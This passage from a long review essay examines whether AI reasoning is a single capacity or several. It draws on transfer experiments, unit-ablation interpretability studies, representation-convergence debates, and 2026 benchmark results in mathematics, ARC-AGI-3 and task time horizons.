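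The comparison is weak evidence about transfer, however. Qwen3 uses the same network with and without reasoning, so those pairs test the effect of thinking longer, not of training in mathematics. A length limit may also have cut off some answers. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens where they could, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Forcing the smaller Qwen model to stop reasoning and answer earlier raised its score to 70.6 percent, which would make sense if the limit had been cutting off its answers.

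*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) proposes that training with verifiable rewards makes models more consistent when the details of a question change, without giving them new ways to reason about people. If so, training on mathematics could help a model apply the social understanding it already has.

Training a model on social problems can fail to produce a broad skill. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of theory-of-mind questions, separately and in combination. Training on one set, FANToM, raised the model's score on it from 27 to 91.5 percent. But none of the versions was trained on a further set, OpenToM, and they all scored between 56.9 and 61.8 percent on it, close to the original model's 59.2. Training on a different set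 lowered the FANToM score to 14.5 percent.

After practising HiToM stories with up to three levels of belief, a model scored 94.2 percent on questions with four levels but only 73.3 percent on questions with one. Someone who understood the stories should find the one-level questions easiest, so the model had probably learned a pattern in the way a computer generated the stories.

Evidence for transfer in the other direction, from social games to mathematics, is somewhat more encouraging. In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) had language models play murder-mystery games, in which the murderer tries to escape suspicion while the others question each other and vote. Their method treated every move by a winning player as good and every move by a losing player as bad, with adjustments for roles that win more often. After training, a small Qwen model typically gained 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points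 on tests of mathematics and following instructions. Training on complicated mysteries helped more than training on simple ones.

Cai and colleagues compared their method with other ways of training on the games, but not with the same amount of practice on a task that doesn't involve people, so the gains could come from general improvement. Murder mysteries also require players to eliminate suspects and spot contradictions, so they exercise logic as well as social understanding. A game about comforting a friend would better separate the two.

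### Learning about objects

Experiments on physical prediction mostly train a model on one physical task and test it on another. This is an easier test than transfer from mathematics, but models do not pass it reliably. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used a simulated environment to train models that process images and text. The models improved at the task they practised but did not reliably improve at related tasks, even when the tasks looked alike and followed the same physical principles. Letting the models act on the simulated world did not change this result.

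The result counts against a simple version of the grounding argument, in which a system needs only to act on objects to learn how they behave. But *PhysEvolve* (2026) reports more transfer within physics. Its model practised only with simulations of rigid objects, then improved on questions about cloth, rope, liquids and soft bodies. The researchers think it learned a general way to work out what would change if someone removed part of a scene. Both experiments used simulations, which leave out much of what a person would feel when handling real objects.

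*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that strong verbal reasoning generally does not produce robust physical prediction or control. This comparison of abilities does not show whether training in one domain helps another, because a model could lack physical skill even if its mathematics training had helped a little.

### Web data for robots

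Robotics researchers have tested transfer from language and pictures more thoroughly, because robot demonstrations are much harder to collect than web pages. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 represented a robot's movements as tokens, like words, so that one network could learn from both web data and robot demonstrations. The robot could handle some objects and follow some instructions that its demonstrations had not included.

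Later work supports the idea. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) compared robot models trained only on robot data with models also trained on other sources. Adding ordinary pictures with text substantially improved performance under changed conditions. Adding detailed verbal descriptions of the robot data, or data from other kinds of robot, also helped with new tasks and with following instructions. Neither of these two additions significantly changed performance on tasks and conditions already covered in the robot training.

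The pattern suggests that the extra data mainly help a robot recognise what is in front of it and what someone wants done. This partly supports Rothschild's claim that language carries knowledge across domains. However, the web data do not replace demonstrations, and a robot may still drop an object it recognises.

Learning movements can also interfere with what a network learned from the web. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) tries to prevent this, partly by continuing to train on pictures and text, and tests robots with new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. Interference does not always occur when training is combined. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), one model trained on several kinds of robot did not perform significantly worse than models trained on each kind separately.

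Few experiments test whether robot data improve reasoning in text. The closest evidence comes from *Play to Generalize* (2025), which trained a model on simple video games, such as steering a snake and judging how an object has rotated. Reinforcement learning on the games improved the model's results in mathematics by 12.3 percent overall, while training by imitation lowered them by 1.9 percent. The snake game mainly helped with coordinates and algebraic expressions, and the rotation game with angles and lengths. If the model had only learned to format its answers better, it would have improved about equally in all of these areas, so the differences are good evidence that something more specific carried over.

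*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that models trained on text-based games improved by 21.8 percent in algebra, although they made little progress at the games. Skill at the games is therefore unlikely to explain the gain in algebra. The training may have taught the models to work more carefully, or simply to present their answers properly.

### A shared skill or earlier training

Even when practice in mathematics really improves a model's performance in other subjects, the improvement has two possible explanations. The practice may develop a skill that those subjects also need, such as checking each step. Or the model may already have learned those subjects from its original training text, and the practice makes it use that knowledge more reliably. Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect progress in domains that the training text barely covers.

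Some evidence favours a shared skill. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics changed how the model used words such as "but" and "so", which often mark a correction or an inference. *SPIRAL* (2025) looked for common ways of reasoning in a model that had practised competitive games. Working through cases one by one appeared at a rate of 72 percent in games and 71 percent in mathematics, while calculating expected values fell from 78 percent in games to 28 percent in mathematics. But another language model did this analysis, and it was instructed to treat any pattern present in both as transfer, even though the game-trained model might have worked through cases in mathematics before it played any games.

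Other evidence favours earlier training as the explanation. Mathematics, code and science, which improved readily in Cheng, Hao and colleagues' experiment, are also common in the text that Qwen models learn from. The researchers cite work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random or wrong. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are correct, so they must have brought out something the models could already do. The effect was much weaker in other model families.

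Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that mathematics training raised Qwen's success on MATH500 from 73.0 to 87.1 percent with one attempt per problem. With 1,024 attempts, however, the original model solved 97.8 percent and the trained model 96.6. The training had made success more dependable without widening the range of problems the model could solve. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, mathematics training raised success from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

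The same researchers offer a mathematical account in which one process causes both gains and losses. A model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes it favour strategies that worked in training and otherwise keeps its earlier preferences. If any suitable strategy leads to the right answer, the chance of success on a new problem after training is

π₀(*S* ∩ *M*) / π₀(*S*),

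where *S* is the set of strategies that training favours, *M* is the set that works on the new problem, and π₀ is the probability that the untrained model would choose a strategy in the set.

In an invented example, an untrained model works through cases 40 percent of the time, writes an equation 30 percent, looks for a similar problem 20 percent and pictures the scene 10 percent. After mathematics training, it uses only cases and equations, in the same ratio as before. On a new problem that can be solved only by working through cases, its success rate rises from 40 percent to 40/70, or 57 percent. On one that can be solved only by picturing the scene, its success rate falls from 10 percent to zero. The first test shows transfer and the second shows forgetting, although the model has learned no new strategy.

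The account is a considerable simplification, and real training may also add new strategies. When the researchers compared 16 answers per question from each model, 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that the untrained model had not used on that question. But 16 answers are too few to show that the untrained model would never use those approaches.

Separating the two explanations properly would require control over the original training text. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, where they trained models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens carefully separated by domain. Code on its own improved programming but competed with performance on difficult mathematics, although developers often assume that it improves reasoning in general. Text that combined code or mathematics with explanations better accounted for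 the gains in reasoning. A similar experiment could leave out text about objects, add practice in mathematics, and test whether the model got better at predicting which way a stack of plates would fall.

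## Whether models use the same internal parts for each kind of reasoning

Language models contain small groups of units that matter much more for one kind of reasoning than for others. Researchers have found such groups most reliably for language and least reliably for reasoning about people. Models also seem to have a small set of concepts that many different operations use, so the same network can contain both specialised and shared parts.

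### Finding units and disabling them

A unit is one of the numbers that make up a network's internal state as it processes text. To find the units an ability depends on, researchers borrow a method called a localizer, which neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They pick out the units that respond more to inputs that require the ability than to similar inputs that don't. As with brain scans, a strong response doesn't by itself show that a unit is needed, so they then disable those units, often by setting them to zero, and see which test scores fall.

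Disabling any part of a network may do some general damage, so the experiment needs a control. Researchers usually disable the same number of randomly chosen units. If scores fall just as far, the units from the localizer are no more important to the task than the random ones.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the localizer for language to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The localizer consists of 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". The researchers recorded how each of the model's 131,072 units responded to both sets, and ranked the units by how much more they responded to the sentences. They then disabled the top 1 percent, about 1,300 units, and had the model continue "The quick brown fox". It wrote "of An O of An O of" instead of its usual "jumps over the lazy dog".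 When the researchers disabled random units instead, the model wrote the usual ending.

All ten models in the experiment depended on their language units in this way. Disabling 0.125 percent of units, about 160 in the Llama model, clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. Models lost much more of their ability to judge grammar and sentiment than of their ability to tell whether a passage answers a question.

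### Units for hard problems and for beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for counterparts of the brain's multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks. They looked for the first by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for the second by comparing stories about mistaken beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, a test also used to locate this network in people. They again disabled the top 1 percent of units in ten models. The arithmetic units mattered more than random units for difficult mathematics problems in only three models, and the theory-of-mind units mattered more than random units for questions about mistaken beliefs in only four.

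None of those models had more than 13 billion parameters, and each ability had only one test. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They added a second control, the units that responded least during the task. Disabling the localizer's units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, disabling the least responsive units did significantly more damage than disabling the supposed mathematics units.

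On all three theory-of-mind tests, disabling the arithmetic units also lowered scores more than disabling the theory-of-mind units. The arithmetic localizer probably works badly, since the units it found had no special importance for mathematics either. The result is therefore weak evidence for the one-capacity view that models understand beliefs with the same machinery they use for hard problems. Jamaa and colleagues suspect the localizer's inputs were too narrow, since the arithmetic was all addition and subtraction.

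Social reasoning may also share parts with language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes experiments that disabled groups of units in 13 models, and presents evidence that the models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words).

AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot understand a question in words, so it fails every verbal task. Their language localizer therefore cannot be used to create a model counterpart of the brain-damaged men with severe aphasia who could still do long division.

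### Four domains in the same model

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided the localizer's main weakness by ranking units according to their estimated effect on the answer. Every problem had two versions with different right answers. "The keys on the table", for example, needs the verb "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". Each unit's score was

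(*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*,

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the unit's activity in the two versions, and *g* is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the unit's activity changes slightly. A unit that distinguishes "key" from "keys" but has no influence on the verb gets a score near zero.

The researchers tested six open models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The physical tasks included predicting whether a rubber duck floats and whether a glass lamp shade breaks when it falls. The social tasks included working out how someone feels after losing a competition. For each task, the researchers listed the 0.1 percent of units with the highest scores. When two tasks came from the same domain, 12.9 percent of the units on either list were on both, compared with 3.0 percent when the tasks came from different domains.

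They then interfered with the units from one task and tested the model on the other tasks. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the units | Number of tasks | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, logic and code | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
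| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning. This is much better evidence than the localizer results for the view that reasoning is several capacities, and it covers all four domains in the same models.

Some of the separation comes from the choice of tasks. The mathematical set includes adding two numbers written in digits, adding two numbers written in words, and adding three numbers, so it is not surprising that these tasks share units. The social set ranges from emotions to beliefs to moral rules, and it showed the smallest effect. Human test scores also did not settle whether social reasoning is one ability or several.

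The interference was also harsher than switching units off, because the researchers gave each unit the activity it would have had in the other version of the problem, which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. When they instead set the units to zero in one Qwen model, accuracy on other physical tasks fell by 3.7 points rather than 14.9, and on other mathematical tasks by 6.2 rather than 32.9. The effects still differed by domain, but the model could evidently do most of its reasoning without these units.

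Even the small overlap between domains is far more than chance would produce. Two random lists of 2,000 units from a network with two million would share about two units, while the lists for two domains, with an overlap of 3.0 percent, share about 117. The overlap also grows as the lists get longer. With the top 5 percent of units, it was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent between them. Interfering with that many units in the Qwen model lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points in other domains. The less influential units are therefore much more widely shared than the most influential ones, which are fairly specialised.

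Han, Andreas and colleagues did not report what happens when they interfere with random units. This matters little for the damage within a domain, because units from other domains serve as an equally large control. But without a random-unit result, the 16.6-point loss could come either from parts that the domains share or from the general harm of disturbing a twentieth of the units.

### Separation that comes from the text

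The brain handles language, understanding other people and some physical reasoning in partly separate areas. Models show a similar pattern, which Han, Andreas and colleagues think points to a general principle of intelligent systems. They compare the similarity to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats. Saving energy might explain specialised areas in a brain but not in a model, because nothing in a model's training penalises it for using more units. They suggest that separation stops computations from interfering with one another and stops learning in one domain from overwriting what the network has learned in another.

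But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are not independent of human brains. People describe falling objects and quarrels between friends in different words, and usually in different documents. A network could separate these subjects because they appear separately in its training text, even if both require the same kind of reasoning.

The researchers tested part of this explanation in two ways. First, they grouped the 46 tasks by how similar their questions were in wording or meaning. On an index where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the grouping by shared units. Second, they repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an early and very small OpenAI model that handles grammar well but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Its units separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but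 did not separate those three from each other.

The wording of the questions therefore does not account for the whole pattern. However, GPT-2 is a limited control because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which left little reasoning for the method to find. Neither check explains why a capable model develops separate units. Researchers could find out by training two copies of a network, one on ordinary text and the other on text that constantly mixes the subjects, such as stories that depend on a motive, a calculation and the path of a bullet. If the units were much less separate in the second copy, much of the separation would come from how people organise their writing.

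### A common workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) reports evidence of shared machinery in Anthropic's Claude models. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors and a small shared space whose information is available to all of them.

The researchers looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the model's internal state would affect the words it produces then or later, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. With *h* for the state at that layer and *h*_final for the state at the last layer, the average is

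*J* = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*].

Multiplying a state by *J* and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the state that a few such words can describe.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 problems with a hidden step like this, the answer changed to match the new component 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

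Different operations can use the same component. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 replacements worked, rising to 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the method may fail to capture how it represents them. This uncertainty weakens the evidence that arithmetic uses the same store, although the steps 21, 42 and 49 did appear in order when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

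The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's state. To test whether it has a special role, the researchers split their representation of each hidden concept into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Replacing the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of 90 problems, compared with 28 percent for the outside part. The outside part is a stricter control than random units because it also carries information about the concept.

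Some tasks do not depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Since many tasks need the J-space and some do not, it looks more like one of the executive processes in Kovacs and Conway's theory than like a general ability behind every test.

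A model could have both a common workspace and specialised units. Suppose the robot clerk has separate programs for accounts and quarrels, and both write their intermediate results on one noticeboard. Deleting the accounts program would leave the quarrels program intact, but wiping the noticeboard would harm both. The workspace experiments show that different operations can read the same concept, but they don't show that one operation does the reasoning in every domain. The trials with countries, months, animals and number words also tested mostly factual knowledge, which is quite different from predicting a collision or calming an angry customer.

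Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Claude models because they cannot inspect the models' internal states, but they can apply the method to open models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example this way.

### Whether text and image models converge

Separate networks might also share a way of representing the world. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks' internal representations converge as the networks grow and learn from more data, whether the data are text, images or sound. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, text could eventually provide much of what sight does, contrary to the third premise of the grounding argument.

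*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the evidence, which came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, the test finds the ten other pictures that an image model represents most similarly. It then finds the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and counts how many of the ten belong to the same pictures. For one pair of models, an average of 13.5% matched, compared with about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues had found that stronger language models agreed more with image models.

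With so few pictures, the nearest match for a car may be any other car, so two models can agree even if they represent cars quite differently. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million pictures instead, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It did not drop this way between two models trained on images or two trained on text. Among recent language models, the advantage of stronger models also levelled off.

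Gröger and colleagues (2026) made a statistical criticism in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that network size can inflate measures of similarity. After they corrected for this, overall similarity largely stopped growing with size, but agreement about which items are neighbours still grew. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about a thousand items, even this agreement reflects only broad categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation, and recommends studying how models use their representations in actual tasks.

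The missing detail matters for physical reasoning. In a large collection, an image model may match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches it with captions about the same make of car. Both models identify it as a car, but a robot reaching for the door handle also needs the car's orientation. Richer captions did not close the gap, which is some evidence that text models lack more than fuller descriptions of what things look like.

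## How current systems perform in the four domains

By late 2026 an AI model had proved results that mathematicians had wanted for decades, while robots still failed to complete much ordinary housework. Models write fluently but sometimes miss the point of a simple question, and their understanding of other people is hard to measure. Several explanations exist for this unevenness, but none accounts for all of it. Self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs are the hardest cases for these explanations to cover.

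### Known answers and open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. An expert can take weeks to solve one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems Epoch AI kept private, or 13 percent. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026, which left 43, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent, which would be 42 of the 43.

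OpenAI funded the test and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems, which is a reason for caution. But a model that failed only one problem must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI couldn't see. A more important limit is that every problem has a known answer and a program marks only the model's final answer, so a model can get full marks even if its argument has gaps.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a test without that weakness. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, which Bloom picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved only two, or 3 percent, but mathematicians had not solved any of the 68 when Bloom chose them.

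The largest body of evidence is a set of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. An internal model, not yet available to the public, produced them. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

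| Problems | Model | Claimed successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (43 problems) | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | The known answer |
| FrontierMath Erdős (68 open problems) | GPT-6 Astra | 3% | A proof or disproof in Lean |
| OpenAI's October release (about 4,000 open problems) | Internal model | About 6% | A full solution, by OpenAI's own count |

The three percentages differ mainly because the problems differ, so none of them measures AI's overall level in mathematics. The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, which is strong evidence that the model's mathematical ability is general, but they are a selection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y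 cuestionamientos* (2026). Some of the questions the model answered are so specific that other mathematicians suspect it posed them itself.

### Which proofs a computer has checked

About 42 percent of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean. This rules out a faulty step in the Lean version, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians asked about. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet made this check for the release.

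That confirmation is easy for the most celebrated result, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. This function governs how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its important zeros lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. Nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width between that line and the line where the real part is 1. The model's 199-page paper excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8).

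The Lean statement of this theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the check. According to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved the theorem would immediately win a Fields Medal. But the method may be less novel than the theorem, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

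Other results are far less certain. One manuscript contains a claimed 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other results from the same release, and nobody has confirmed any of the three.

Such chains of dependence have already caused trouble. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. Sutherland expects most of the remaining proofs to be correct or fixable and a few to have serious errors.

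On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's work on two of them, including a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. The third is a claimed 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is logically well founded. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI has given that proof only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is right before they release it. The result shouldn't count as part of the record until outsiders can read the proof.

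### Missing the point in words

Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Most people find this question very easy, but the chatbots told him to walk, The Indian Express reported in 2026.

The chatbots handled the vocabulary and grammar but overlooked that the car has to get to the shop too. A person might notice this by picturing the scene or by thinking about what the speaker wants, so the mistake could count as linguistic, physical or social. A single trick question also doesn't show how often a model makes such mistakes, and well-known mistakes tend to disappear. Models were once notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, researchers at the laboratories could already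 see that the next generation would get it right.

We can learn more from mathematicians' complaints about the October manuscripts, because the model had evidently worked out what it needed to explain in them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was kinder and thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones had.

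These are individual reactions, and specialists often find one another's papers hard to follow. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and has promised clearer writing in future. Still, the reactions fit the complaints about the Navier–Stokes proof. A good explanation depends on what the reader already knows, and working that out is partly a social skill.

### Objects and people

For housework, the main results are still Figure's unreviewed claim of 56 percent in unfamiliar homes and Butter-Bench, in which the best language models of 2025 scored less than half as much as people. Models are better at answering questions about videos. In 2025 several could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro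 scored 81.7 percent on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. But questions about what happened in a video don't test whether a model can predict what will happen next, which intuitive physics requires.

The social evidence has the opposite problem, since the tests are easy to give but hard to interpret. Sarangi and Salam found that practice can raise a theory-of-mind score without producing a broader skill. Gong and colleagues' results predate Astra. OpenAI says Astra is substantially better at understanding what users intend, but this is the company's own assessment, and it concerns people giving instructions, who have a strong reason to make their wishes clear.

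Live interaction would be a better test, as Thorndike argued in 1920, but it is hard to decide what to measure. Persuasion is easy to measure, because researchers can count how many people change their minds or give money, but a system can persuade people without understanding them. A charity's poster, for example, raises money from passers-by without containing any information about them. A language model can also produce more facts and arguments in a minute than most people can in an hour, and the quantity alone will persuade some listeners. To test understanding, researchers would have to ask the model to predict which argument would persuade a particular person and which would offend them.

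### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, comes closer to testing how a system handles unfamiliar problems in general. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and says people can solve all of them. The leading AI systems at first mastered none of the games.

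In September Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

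Playing with the Standard harness is a little like playing chess with amnesia and a notepad. The other harness gives the player a memory. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and these are some of the scores in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

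Once Astra could remember its earlier reasoning, the amount of further reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the reasoning effort set to none, Astra still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. Much of the apparent inability to learn the games was therefore a failure to keep track of earlier reasoning. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same thing in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

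The Standard score is the fair one for comparing companies. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which exaggerates the improvement because only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The higher score seems more relevant for judging what a system can do, since the Standard harness wipes the system's memory between moves, which no test of people does.

ARC Prize also counted how many actions each player needed. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. This is surprising because ARC Prize had expected the measure to keep separating people from machines. The result counts against the idea that AI systems always need far more experience than people to learn something new.

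Astra reduced each game to an algebra-like shorthand that recorded where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. When another harness allowed it to run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze and then added rules for combat and moving guards. A supporter of the one-capacity view can fairly argue that Astra was using the skills behind mathematics and programming to solve a different kind of problem.

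But the games are unusually well suited to this treatment, because their rules are exact and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. How a wet glass will behave is harder to predict, and how an upset friend will react is harder still. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. The results do not show whether Astra could learn as quickly where no short set of rules describes the situation.

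### The length of task a system can finish

METR's 2025 article offers the broadest attempt to put different domains on one scale. It measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time. If a person needs time *t* for a task and the system's horizon is *h*, the chance of success is roughly

*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*))),

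where *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With no guessing and a typical *β* of 0.6, a system with a horizon of one hour should succeed at 65 percent of half-hour tasks and 35 percent of two-hour tasks.

METR applied this to nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software. The levels date from the first half of 2025, and current models far exceed them, so the comparison between domains matters more than the specific number of minutes.

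| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not on the same scale | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

Two domains can differ in level and still improve at the same rate. Computer use was about two years behind mathematics and software but was improving just as fast. Self-driving improved at a different rate. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only about 2.3-fold.

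METR calls these estimates noisy. Several benchmarks had published only an overall score, so the researchers had to assume that *β* was 0.6. They also estimated how long people need for many of the tasks, in one case partly from an author's experience of taking the school mathematics competition AIME. When they applied this rougher method to METR's own software tasks, the results were usually within 25 percent of the original ones, which supports the method for that benchmark but not for the others. Only one domain had very short horizons, so the data cannot show whether lagging domains usually catch up.

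The method also fails where longer tasks are not harder. The length of a video barely affects how well models answer questions about it, so the table gives no horizon for video questions.

The comparison also leaves out much human work. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test. Both require understanding other people, and nursing also requires careful physical work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, a view it repeats in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

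### Jagged intelligence

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. He wrote in 2024 that AI systems do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others, and that it is not always obvious which are which. He described human abilities, by contrast, as highly correlated and improving together from birth to adulthood.

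Such jaggedness within a single system is compatible with the finding that AI benchmark scores correlate more strongly than people's test scores, because a correlation describes how systems differ from one another. Suppose that every model on the market is superb at proving theorems and poor at kitchen tasks, and that the newer ones are somewhat better at both. The scores will correlate strongly across models, yet each model will be very uneven compared with a person.

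Karpathy also slightly overstates how uniform human abilities are, since skill at reasoning about people correlates only weakly with skill at reasoning about things. LeCun's chess example suggests that human abilities seem uniform partly because we use human performance as the standard.

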